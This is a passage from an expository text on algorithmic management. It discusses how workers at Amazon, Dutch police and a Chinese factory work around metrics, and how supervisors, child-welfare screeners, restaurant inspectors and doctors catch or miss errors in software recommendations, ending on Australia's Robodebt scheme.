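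A manager who saw staff splitting tickets would learn that the limit does not suit a fifth of the work. People seldom bother to work around a rule that suits their work, so a workaround is evidence that something is wrong with the rule. But in the record, the average ticket takes eight minutes, although the average problem takes 11.2. A manager who sees only the record may therefore think the limit is generous and tighten it. If staff had simply followed the rule, the record would have shown 20 late tickets in every 100, and somebody would probably have asked why.

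People also work around rules to look busy or to go home early. An agent who splits tickets to give a customer enough time leaves the same record as one who splits them to appear productive. To tell the two apart, a manager needs to know why each agent split the tickets.

### Rates and time off task at Amazon

Workers in Amazon's warehouses answer both to software and to managers on the floor. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports on two years of ethnographic research into how they cope. In September 2020, Cheon began following three online communities run by the workers, and later interviewed 16 members, who worked at 16 warehouses in 12 US states, for an average of 81 minutes each. None of the interviewees was a manager, and Cheon had no access to the warehouses, so the study records how workers understand the system, which may differ from how Amazon designed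 it.

A worker's rate is the number of tasks completed per hour. According to the online discussions, newly hired pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, have to manage over 200 items an hour. In peak season managers expect 420, or one every 8.6 seconds. Every item, shelf, container, workstation and worker's badge has a barcode, and the software calculates the rate from the time between scans. It records gaps above a certain length as "time off task". Interviewees' figures for this threshold ranged from two to five minutes, and one said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant instant dismissal.

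Scans capture stowing, picking and packing. They miss what workers call indirect work, such as restocking a packing station, clearing away empty containers or training a new colleague, so somebody has to enter it by hand. One trainer explained that the computer showed them doing nothing until the work was entered. The trainer also complained that the rate gives no credit for large items that are hard to handle.

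When the software records a gap, a manager asks the worker to account for it. One interviewee called this "bridging dead time". The worker might say that a conveyor stopped or that the scanner logged them out, and the manager decides whether to clear the record. Some managers accept such explanations, while others give a warning. One worker, whom the system had wrongly listed as being on a break for an hour, thought she was lucky to be on good terms with her managers.

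Managers could learn a lot from these conversations about where the rates don't fit the work, but the interviewees describe the conversations as a way to decide whether a particular worker is to blame. If a faulty conveyor causes 30 gaps and a manager clears them one by one, 30 workers escape a warning, and nobody has to ask whether the rate should allow for breakdowns. The data could help answer that kind of question. One interviewee who had handled the data said it could show that people picking from a certain aisle were 10% slower, which would suggest a problem with the aisle more than with the pickers.

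One interviewee said that managers edit workers' activity records and "hide hours in the system" to avoid showing poor throughput, which is total volume divided by total hours. For example, a hypothetical shift that handles 100,000 items in 1,000 hours has a throughput of 100 items per hour. If the manager moves 50 of those hours into a category that the calculation leaves out, throughput rises to 105.3, although nobody has worked faster. Head office might then expect 105 from every shift. But the interviewee was guessing at managers' motives, and a manager who moves hours may sometimes be correcting a real mistake.

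### Tricks as work games

Workers also have what they call tricks for improving their own figures. The last column of this table is an interpretation, since Cheon and Erickson did not study how managers understood the tricks.

| Trick | What the worker does | What the software records | What a manager could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual picking | Prints the barcodes of items and shelves and scans them all in one place | A very fast picker | The prescribed route involves needless walking |
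| Batch stowing | Scans a book and its shelf ten times, then puts ten copies away together | Ten separate tasks, each done quickly | Handling each copy separately wastes time |
| Cherry-picking | Logs out for five minutes so that the software gives a scattered route to somebody else | A good rate for this worker and probably a poor one for a colleague | Some routes are too scattered for the rate |
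| Covering for a friend | Stows an item at the friend's station while the friend is away | Uninterrupted work by both | The time allowed between scans is too short for a trip to the toilet |

The first two tricks may save Amazon time, but batch stowing works only if the worker counts correctly. If a worker scans ten books and shelves nine, the website will offer a copy that isn't there. The interviewee who described this trick also said that mismatches between the warehouse and the online store were Amazon's biggest issue. A trick can therefore raise the rate while risking inventory errors that matter more to the company.

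Cheon and Erickson explain the tricks as work games, an idea they take from Burawoy's study of machine operators. Workers invent these games themselves, and playing them gives workers some control over tedious work. But if Burawoy was right that players accept the rules, a picker who takes pride in beating the rate has accepted it as the target.

Most of the tricks, such as virtual picking, are what Cheon and Erickson call active consenting-resistance, in which the worker deceives the software but pursues the high rate that management wants. In passive consenting-resistance, the worker breaks a rule without anyone noticing, for instance by resting on a case of water because the workstation has no chair. Workers who hide in the toilets or clock in from elsewhere with a fake GPS app no longer pursue that rate, which Cheon and Erickson call non-consenting resistance.

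If this is right, companies will find it hardest to notice the workarounds they could learn the most from. A manager will look into a worker's absence, if only to punish it, but when a picker finds a better method, the manager sees only a good score. A company that is pleased with the score has little reason to investigate. Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to act against the tricks they describe, because most of them serve its interest in high rates.

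Their interviewees fit Burawoy's theory less well in another respect. They played the game but still criticized its rules at length, including how it treated breaks, breakdowns and bulky items. They seem to have lacked people who would listen more than they lacked a critical attitude. Because they worked fast at isolated stations, they had little chance to talk to colleagues, so they exchanged tips and complaints in online communities. Anyone could join these, including an Amazon manager who wanted to know what was wrong with the rates. Amazon also surveys workers when they log in. Two interviewees recalled being asked whether their manager treats them more like a number than a person. Workers could use that question to criticize their manager, but not the metrics used to judge them.

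### Police officers who avoided the report

Amazon's scanners record most of the work as it happens, but police officers write many of their own records afterwards, which gives them a reason to consider the report when choosing what work to do. Besides studying the Crime Anticipation System, Waardenburg spent eight months with the emergency response department of a large Dutch city and observed 109 shifts, noting every 15 minutes what the officers were doing. In a nine-hour shift, they spent about three hours writing reports and two and a half responding to incidents.

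When the control centre sends officers to an incident, its software attaches their call signs to the case, and their chiefs can see which reports are missing. Officers could therefore avoid writing a report only by not being sent to the incident. They pressed 1 on their radios to show that they were available and 4 to show that they were not, and some left the radio on 4 while driving around with nothing urgent to do. Reporting a bicycle theft could take hours, and one officer said that if the control centre asked for somebody to take one at the end of a night shift, hardly anyone answered.

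On one patrol, every officer was showing as unavailable when the control centre asked for help with an emergency, and nobody answered. When the control centre explained that several men were pushing a screaming girl into a car, at least five pairs of officers reported that they were free. The pair closest to the scene could not get through, and they had driven past it without knowing where to look.

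Officers also avoided arrests, sometimes out of sympathy. If a first-time shoplifter had taken an energy drink and a chocolate bar, they tried to persuade the shop to settle for a fine and a ban, which kept the person out of the database. One officer worried that a label such as "resistance perpetrator" could follow somebody for years after a single bad day. Two others decided against arresting a boy for disturbing public order simply because reporting it would cause "too much hassle".

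Waardenburg argues that the officers mostly adjusted their work to suit the reports, rather than misrepresenting it. A chief could then check every report against the facts, find no errors and still get a false picture of the city. But one of her examples does involve a changed fact. An officer had found a man sleeping on a station platform, in an area he was banned from, and the software would not accept the label for trespassing. A senior colleague suggested changing the location to the waiting area, and that worked.

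Waardenburg did not trace how such choices affected later decisions, so what follows is inference. Officers treat somebody as a first offender if the database contains no earlier offence. If they settle the first theft informally, the same person looks like a first offender the next time and may get off lightly again. After five thefts, the database could still contain no offence by that person. The later version of the Crime Anticipation System counted known suspects living near each square. If officers also settled some of the crimes it predicted informally, a district with lenient officers would have appeared to have fewer suspects and so to need fewer patrols.

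The radio signals could also mislead planners. Suppose ten cars are on patrol, four are busy, and the officers in three more signal that they are unavailable so they can avoid writing reports. A chief who relies on the signals sees seven busy cars and may ask for more officers. Shorter forms might help more, since the new officers would also have reports to write.

Even a chief who noticed the missing arrests could not tell from the data whether officers were being humane or saving themselves an hour of typing. The officers could explain, but they had learned that being candid was risky. One nearly lost his job after noting in a burglary report that the victim seemed unstable. He had meant the note for colleagues, but the system automatically sent it to the victim, who complained. Another officer was wearing an optional body camera when he shot a man who was threatening him with a knife.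 The case went to court because the footage showed that the man had not been moving towards him, though the same footage persuaded the court that the officer had acted in self-defence.

### Watching more closely and learning less

A manager who distrusts the records could watch the work instead, but *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) found that this can backfire. The study took place at the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China, where managers could see clearly across floors the length of several football fields. Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers, and only three managers knew who they were.

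The students' colleagues soon taught them faster ways of working and told them to stop using them whenever a manager came near. The rules required workers to attach barcode stickers to protective covers one at a time and scan each board afterwards. Instead, the workers scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll and applied them in batches, which one student judged at least four times faster. They earned a flat rate per shift, so working faster did not raise their pay. They kept quiet and left the suggestion boxes empty because managers would have asked for data they did not have, and would have blamed any later problem on the departure from the rules.

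Management's figures became unreliable as a result. A whiteboard at each line showed production for every hour, and one student noticed that the man filling it in wrote 240 each time without checking the real count. On one stretch of line, 17 people were working at 13 stations meant for one person each, and the extra workers disappeared when visitors came. A manager who divided the output by 13 would have overestimated output per person by about 31%. Workers complained that managers didn't know how the line really ran, but the workers were partly responsible for that.

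Bernstein returned to run an experiment. The original plan was to make the lines more visible, but a worker remarked that they could be much more productive with curtains all round. The factory had 16 lines making data cards for computers, and each line ran a day and a night shift, for a total of 32 line-shifts. Bernstein chose two lines at random and surrounded them with curtains for five months, leaving the other 28 line-shifts for comparison. Managers could still walk in, and the computer system still reported output in real time.

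| Defect-free units per hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The effect of the curtains is the difference between the two changes:

24.0 − (−0.9) = 24.9 units per hour

Subtracting the change on the other lines removes the effect of anything that affected the whole factory, such as a shift in demand. The gain is about 11.5% of the curtained lines' earlier output. Bernstein estimates a gain of 14 to 17 units when he allows for differences between individual lines, and 21 units under a stricter test, with a margin of error from about 2.5 to 40. Because only two lines were curtained, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear. The night shift's output also rose, even though its workers believed the curtains were there for the day shift, which makes it less likely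 that workers tried harder simply because they were being studied.

The workers attributed about a third of the improvement to adjusting the line when something went wrong, a third to trying out new ideas before having to defend them, and a third to fewer interruptions. In the first week, students working on the lines counted 16 innovations, some of them old ideas that workers had not yet had a chance to try.

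Watching workers more closely can give managers more observations but make each one less informative. Suppose workers on a production line use their own, faster method except when a manager is watching, and the manager watches for one hour in ten. The manager sees only the official method. Watching for two hours in ten doubles the observations without revealing the workers' method, and the line works at the slower pace for another hour in ten.

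Workers can't tell when software is about to observe them, so they can't change their methods only for those moments, but they can still change what it records, as Amazon's pickers do with printed barcodes. In a later review, *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein describes a shift from people observing technology to technology observing people, and finds that managers have considered observation almost entirely from the observer's point of view.

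The experiment doesn't show that managers should generally stop watching workers. A count of defect-free devices is close to what the factory wanted, so managers could safely judge the lines by their results. If a call centre stopped watching its agents and looked only at their empathy scores, the agents would have more room to game the scores. The benefit may also depend on giving privacy to a whole group, since Bernstein cites a study in which supermarket cashiers worked faster within sight of fast colleagues. The factory closed or changed most of the lines before Bernstein could take the curtains down and see whether output fell again.

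### How a workaround reaches someone who can change the rule

Management eventually learned some of what the workers did behind the curtains. After about a month, analysts noticed the higher output in their monthly report, and people went inside to see what was different. The analysts also noticed that the lines had become less uniform, but a line leader said that interest in the results outweighed this concern. The workers now had the kind of evidence managers had always asked for, but they still did not reveal everything. They moved the whiteboard with its smoothed figures outside the curtain and displayed the real figures on screens inside.

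One small improvement needed a manager's help. Workers who loaded software onto the devices could not read its English error messages, so they had to stop and wait for an engineer even when they only needed to try again. On the first day behind the curtain, a junior supervisor told them to copy down every message they did not understand. An English-speaking engineering manager helped translate the list, and the workers began to fix simple faults themselves. This worked because they could admit to the problem without a reprimand, one person collected the examples, and a manager was able and willing to act on them. Although this changed only a procedure, people who found a fault in an objective would need the same three things.

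Workers who disclose a workaround need protection from higher quotas as well as from punishment. A picker who revealed virtual picking might go unpunished, but Amazon might then expect the faster rate from everyone. Workers have reason to be cautious, because the delivery platforms that discovered couriers' loopholes responded with tighter checks. A company could promise not to raise a target for a year after someone discloses a shortcut, but workers will believe this only if the company has kept such promises before.

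*Will Employees Still Speak up Under Algorithmic Management?* (2026) examines whether algorithmic management discourages people from speaking up, using matched data from 351 employees and their supervisors at Meituan, a large Chinese platform company. Employees whose work was more heavily directed, scheduled or monitored by software felt less responsible for improving things and made fewer suggestions. Those who received more feedback from the software felt more responsible and made more suggestions. The negative links were stronger among people who believed that outside forces decided what happened to them at work. The software was not assigned at random, so the cause could partly run the other way. For example, supervisors might give more freedom to employees who show initiative.

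Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Tensions in algorithmic HRM*, describe an "enforced silence" among people who get their work through apps. The systems make it hard for them to express concerns or contest decisions, and some cope informally and on their own instead. People outside the platform company can make the silence worse or relieve it. Amazon's workers likewise share tricks with each other more readily than they report the problem to anyone who could solve it.

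An algorithm might nevertheless be easier to talk to than a boss. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues ran three experiments with imagined workplaces and found that people were more willing to make suggestions to an algorithmic leader than to a human one, though only for cognitive tasks, not emotional ones. Participants considered the algorithm fairer, which made them feel safer. This is compatible with the Meituan study, because software that controls people's work may discourage suggestions even if people would rather give them to software than to a manager. But the participants had no real job to lose, and a suggestion made to software achieves nothing unless the software or someone who reads the suggestion can change the rule.

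A single workaround proves little, so it matters that managers collect the cases. If one Amazon worker stops scanning for six minutes, the reason could be almost anything. But suppose a warehouse kept the explanation for every gap its managers cleared, and 120 of 300 gaps in a month came from scanners logging people out. The warehouse would then know that its data reflected scanner logouts as well as workers' behavior. Formal overrides are designed to leave such a record, but managers get none when a sales force only pretends to follow a model.

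A sympathetic supervisor without authority can make the problem harder to notice. One line leader at the Chinese factory said the best line leaders kept "one eye closed and one eye open", which let workers meet their targets but kept senior managers from learning that the official methods were too slow. An Amazon manager who hears why a worker stopped scanning can clear the gap, but no interviewee described a manager who could lower the rate. If such managers use their discretion more considerately, fewer complaints about the rate will reach the people who set it.

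## What supervisors see and whether they catch wrong decisions

Amazon's warehouse managers learned about gaps in their records because workers explained them. Without such an explanation, a supervisor has to spot a fault from the software's output alone, which requires some understanding of how the software works and some independent knowledge of the case. Most managers who use such software think it improves their decisions, but many can't follow its logic.

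### What managers report

*Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD telephone survey of 6,047 mid-level managers, conducted between June and August 2024 at firms with 20 or more employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. Adoption of algorithmic management averaged 79% in the four European countries, between the figures for Japan and the United States.

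| Software used to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |

More than three quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools on the list. A supervisor at such a firm may have software that assigns, times and scores work, and may know little about that work from other sources.

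Of the managers who use the tools, 60% said the quality of their decisions had improved. The OECD attributes this to more information, faster decisions and more autonomy. Yet nearly two thirds had at least one concern. The most common, at 28%, was that it is unclear who is accountable for a wrong decision. About as many (27%) could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought workers' health was not adequately protected.

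These answers are compatible. A shop manager who used to spend two hours on a rota may now get one in two minutes, with a sales forecast for every hour, and sincerely report a better decision. She may still have no idea why the software puts two people on a Tuesday shift instead of three. At least 24% of managers must have reported both better decisions and a concern, because 60% reported the first and 64% the second, which adds up to 124%. But the 27% who can't follow the logic may not overlap with the 60% at all, so we can't tell from the totals how many managers think their decisions have improved without understanding the recommendations behind them.

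Such answers also cannot show that decisions improved, because a manager sees savings on wages long before any loss of customers. The 27% may be too low, because interviewers asked about problems that managers had observed. A manager who has never tried to follow the software's logic has no difficulty to report, and the Dutch police managers who never asked how their advice was produced might have reported none.

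Managers also disagreed about how the tools affect bias. American managers commonly believed that the tools reduce it, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Each group could be right about its own firms, but few managers could know without comparing outcomes across many people, as the researchers who studied the health-risk and hiring software did.

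When accountability is unclear, a manager may understand a fault and still not get it corrected, because she doesn't know whose job it is to change the objective. *Supervisors or System Stewards?* (2026), a statement by the managers' organization CEC European Managers, argues that managers remain responsible for the effects of algorithmic systems even when software carries out the daily control. It adds that managers need to know enough to question vendors. The OECD's figures suggest that many lack this knowledge.

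### Managers who act when the software prompts them

In *Algorithmic Management*, Wood (2024) distinguishes three levels of automation. Under "conditional" algorithmic management, managers are expected to step in when the system prompts them. Under "high" automation, the system runs without needing them, and under "full" automation they cannot intervene. Most known examples are conditional. In warehouses, for instance, managers encourage or discipline workers when an algorithm prompts them. Wood quotes Briken and Taylor (2018), who studied Amazon workers and concluded that management there "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

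That may overstate the case, since workers interviewed by Cheon and Erickson described managers using their own judgement to decide whether to accept an explanation. But the software had selected which workers the managers questioned. A manager in this position can be fair and attentive in every conversation and still know nothing about the cases that never trigger a prompt.

The same thing can happen in call centres, where some software now guides agents' tone and phone etiquette while they talk. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response to the survey by the trade union body TUAC, 55% of American firms use software to monitor workers' conversations and communications, compared with 6% in Europe and 8% in Japan. Such software can score every call, but a supervisor has time to hear only a few, so what she learns depends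 on which ones she hears.

A hypothetical call centre handles 1,000 calls in a week, and 150 of them leave the caller without help. In 50 of those 150 calls the agent is rude and gets a low score, while in the other 100 the agent is charming and gets a high score. The supervisor can listen to 50 calls.

| How she chooses 50 calls | Failed calls she hears | Failed calls with a high score |
|---|---|---|
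| The software sends her the 50 lowest scores | 50 | 0 |
| She draws 50 at random | 7 or 8 | 5 |

If she listens only to the calls the software sends, every alert will be correct, and she will probably conclude that the scoring works very well. A random sample would contain far fewer failures, but it would almost certainly include at least one call in which a charming agent failed to help the caller. She might use both methods, since the alerts are still better for finding rude agents. If she chose ten of her 50 calls at random each week, she would have about a 65% chance of hearing a high-scoring failure in any week and over a 98% chance within four weeks.

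### Wrong decisions and wrong objectives

A supervisor who reviews decisions one at a time is well placed to catch a case error, which is a recommendation that is wrong for a particular case even by the system's own standard. If scheduling software overlooks a public holiday and schedules only two people for the busiest day of the year, a shop manager will notice and add staff.

An error in the objective is harder to catch. The recommendations serve the working objective well, but that objective is not what the organization wants. Suppose a retailer's software keeps cutting shifts to save wages. A manager who looks at one Tuesday's rota may think two people can just about cope, and approve it. If she does this every week, she may make 52 defensible decisions in a year while the shop loses customers it wanted to keep.

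Goal drift produces objective errors, which people can notice only by comparing many decisions with the intended goal, often long after they were made. A manager could catch every holiday the software leaves out and still never ask whether it should be minimizing wages. Evidence that people catch case errors therefore doesn't show whether they would notice goal drift.

### Child-welfare screeners and faulty scores

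A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see whether people catch errors in individual cases in real work. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to predict two things about each child: whether the authorities will place the child outside the home, and whether somebody will call about the child again. The tool converts the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

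After the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so the tool displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 referrals, after exclusions, from January 2015 to December 2017.

Screeners did well when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underrated ones for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations supported their choices, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited and for 15% of the others in that range.

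Screeners were less successful when the score was too high. The tool marked some calls for an investigation that could be skipped only if a supervisor agreed. Screeners ordered an investigation for 57% of the calls marked this way by mistake, compared with 66% of all calls marked this way.

The screeners had not ignored the tool. For calls whose correct score would have triggered the approval rule, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. But they may not have recognized any particular score as wrong. A screener who hears that a small child has been alone for two days will order an investigation whatever the score. If the score is wrong, she will appear in the data to have caught the error.

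De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well. If newcomers did worse, that would support the view that delegation removes the people who would notice.

The screeners apparently corrected many scores without discovering the fault that produced them. The tool displayed only the final score. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if they had also seen a summary of the inputs, which could have shown no history for a family with a long one. But they add that screeners might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

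The glitch was a fault in the data, and De-Arteaga and colleagues did not set out to test whether screeners would notice a fault in the tool's objective. The county wants to protect children, but the tool predicts placements and further calls. If neighbours report poor families more readily than rich ones, even a tool with perfect data will overrate the danger to poor children. A screener who allowed for this would depart from the correctly calculated score, and researchers who compared her decisions with that score would count her good judgement as a mistake.

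### Restaurant inspectors who preferred their own lists

People can also override a system that is working. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) studied restaurant inspectors in Boston in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*. The city is named only in an earlier version, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (2019). A draft by the same team, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), describes the pilot in detail.

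For eight weeks in early 2016, the city combined three lists of restaurants to inspect. Inspectors made one by ranking the restaurants they intended to visit. A simple algorithm made another by ranking restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more complex algorithm made the third, also using data from the review website Yelp. The city shuffled the top choices together and asked inspectors to work down the combined list. It told them that its data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms. Violations counted for one, two or five points depending on severity.

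| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inspector | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Only the simple algorithm | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Only the complex algorithm | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

Inspectors were thus about half as likely to visit the algorithms' choices as their own, although the algorithms' choices they did visit had over 50% more violation points. At these averages, 20 visits would find about 136 points on an inspector's own list and 234 on the simple algorithm's. The true gain could be smaller, because nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favored the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, but they could not rule out other kinds of selection.

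The inspectors may have been pursuing aims that the algorithms left out. When the city asked why they had departed from the list, they most often said that it ignored distance. Yet an unvisited restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also found little evidence that inspectors did better at reaching overdue or popular restaurants or those with the most serious violations. They suspect that inspectors relied on rules of thumb, such as that older businesses and seafood restaurants have more violations. In the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors partly had other objectives in mind but did not do substantially better on those objectives overall.

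The inspection study comes closer than the child-welfare study to testing for errors in the objective, because the researchers checked whether people were making up for aims it left out. The inspectors had correctly complained that it omitted distance, but that omission does not seem to explain their choices. A manager who receives such a complaint should look into the objective even if she suspects that the people complaining have other reasons.

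The researchers could check only the aims they had data on. They mention deterring violations and treating restaurants fairly as other possible aims, but an inspector who pursued either would seem to be wasting the algorithm's advice. They also note that records of past violations may partly reflect how strict each inspector was. If so, an algorithm trained on those records could send inspectors to restaurants that had strict inspectors in the past instead of those with dirty kitchens, and the pilot did not test whether anyone would notice.

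Interviews with other inspection departments suggest why organizations let people make the final decision. One manager explained that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections as the season approaches, because they get busier and fall behind on hygiene. Software might not account for this. All 29 departments interviewed for the study's draft let inspectors decide which restaurants to visit first, and the published version extended the interviews to 55 departments.

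The child-welfare screeners probably did better with their discretion because they knew things the faulty scores left out, such as what the caller had said and what the records really contained. The inspectors' rules of thumb seem to have been less informative than a plain average of past violations.

### When the machine's help stops

To catch a wrong recommendation, a supervisor must be able to judge the case without the software. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, 2022) tested whether people learn to do this while software is helping them. In October 2021, they recruited 291 people in Britain online for an investment game. In each of 60 rounds, players chose between a risky and a safe investment after seeing four expert opinions of varying reliability. The pattern behind the opinions stayed the same throughout, and players could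 earn more by working it out.

For the first 30 rounds, 149 of the players also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then removed the predictions without warning. The other 142 players never saw any.

| Share of best choices | First 30 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions in the first half only | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| No predictions | 60.2% | 65.1% |

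The predictions helped a lot while players had them, and the players who received them did better over the whole game (66.8% against 62.7%). But after the predictions stopped, these players did 3.2 percentage points worse than those who had practised without help. The gap narrowed as the game went on, so the loss may be temporary where people have time to catch up. The players were beginners, so Bauer and colleagues measured how much people failed to learn, which may differ from how much an experienced supervisor forgets.

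The results also give a rough idea of how well players caught case errors. They rejected about 21% of the predictions. With two options, rejecting a prediction is right exactly when the prediction is wrong. If x is the share of all rounds in which players rightly rejected a prediction, then

0.717 = 0.848 − (0.21 − x) + x

Here 0.848 is the share of predictions that were right, and 0.21 − x is the share of rounds in which players rejected a right prediction. Solving for x gives about 0.04, so players rejected roughly 26% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones, which is not much better than rejecting predictions at random. Bauer and colleagues also found that players became less likely to override wrong predictions as the game went on.

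Players whose first prediction was wrong later followed the model less. After the model was removed, they made the best choice 65.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for the other players who had seen predictions. Bauer and colleagues infer that it helps to remind people that a system can fail. But only about 18 players saw a wrong prediction first, so the inference is weak. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

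The models in these studies were simple by today's standards. When a system is more accurate, people introduce more errors by overriding it indiscriminately. If they rejected 20% of right predictions and 26% of wrong ones from a system that was right 98% of the time, their decisions would be right only about 79% of the time. They would presumably override such a system less often, which would usually be the better choice. But if its objective were wrong, they would see few mistakes that might make them suspicious.

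More recent evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland before and after they began to use such software routinely. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before routine use began and 22.4% afterward, as Sánchez reports. A change in the patients between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

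Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with the software, and recorded how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Examinations with a growth found | Before | With the software | After |
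|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the software helped the less experienced doctors only while it was on. Neither they nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse afterwards than before. However, the margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%. Most of the doctors used the software for only about 100 examinations, though a few did many more, so the trial can't show what happens after years of use.

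Both colonoscopy studies concern the skill doctors need to catch a case error, such as a growth that the software fails to mark. An objective error would be using the software to find more growths when doing so doesn't prevent cancer. Sánchez describes two randomized trials in which such software helped doctors find more adenomas, and in one of them the gain was mostly in small ones. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer. A doctor can check whether a mark on the screen is a growth, but she can't tell from a single examination whether finding more small growths prevents cancer.

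### How to test whether people notice a wrong objective

Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-risk software comes closest to testing whether supervisors notice a wrong target, because the software had one and doctors corrected little of the resulting bias. But the study did not establish whether any of the doctors had recognized the cause or told someone who could change the target.

Other evidence suggests that people can miss even a fault in accuracy when it only shows up across many cases. Sánchez discusses a model that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that when they compared a patient who had sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sánchez notes that clinicians can recognize an explicit contradiction at the bedside,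 but that routine use had not revealed the model's poor performance across patients as a whole.

Looking at overrides together, like collecting the explanations for Amazon's scanning gaps, can make such faults easier to notice. Suppose shop managers change the software's rota 200 times in three months. If the software made scattered mistakes in both directions, about half of the changes would add staff and half would remove them. If 160 add staff, the software is probably scheduling too few people, or managers like having extra help. The company could find out which by running a trial at randomly chosen shops. Allegheny County might have found its glitch similarly, by checking whether screeners overrode low scores most often when certain inputs were zero.

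Researchers could compare how well people notice the two kinds of error by asking experienced shop managers to supervise scheduling software for a simulated chain of shops. One group's software would occasionally make gross mistakes, such as failing to account for a holiday. Another group's would make no such mistakes, but after two simulated weeks it would start minimizing wages instead of trying to keep customers. Both faults would be set to lose the shops the same number of customers. A third group's software would have no fault, so the researchers could measure how often managers raise false alarms.

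The main result would be how many managers correctly described the fault in writing without a prompt, and how long they took. The researchers would also count overrides. If 60% of one group identified the gross mistakes and 30% of the other recognized that the software had the wrong objective, about 42 managers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With more managers, the researchers could show half of each group how many customers returned each week. If that eliminated the difference, managers had lacked the data. Otherwise, they had probably failed to connect the lost customers with the software's objective.

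Managers in a simulation risk nothing by telling head office that its target is wrong, so they may speak up more readily than they would at work. Researchers could also study a real accident like the one in Allegheny County, such as a software update that mistakenly changed the objective for some of a vendor's clients. If they knew the date of the update, they could search subsequent overrides, emails and complaints to find out who noticed, what those people thought was wrong and whom they told.

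## Whether the people affected can challenge the objective

Suppose the help desk's ten-minute limit leads to 200 unfair penalties a month. An agent who spent 24 minutes on a hard problem appeals, and a manager agrees that the problem was hard and cancels the penalty. If staff appeal against a tenth of the penalties and always win, 180 remain and the limit is still ten minutes. From its records, the company could conclude that staff accepted the other 90%. If one agent had instead convinced the company that the limit doesn't suit hard problems, that one challenge would have removed all 200.

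Appeals can reveal a bad rule if somebody counts them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. A platform that reverses so many deactivations has good reason to doubt the rule behind them. But a worker who gets her account back has little reason to keep arguing, and she doesn't know how many others have won.

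### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a rule can stay in use despite successful appeals. Like employees, the welfare recipients it affected had to deal with a computer's finding one case at a time. The *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

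The government wanted to recover benefits it had overpaid. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The tax office knew only what an employer had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. The government's scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the scheme treated the gap as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

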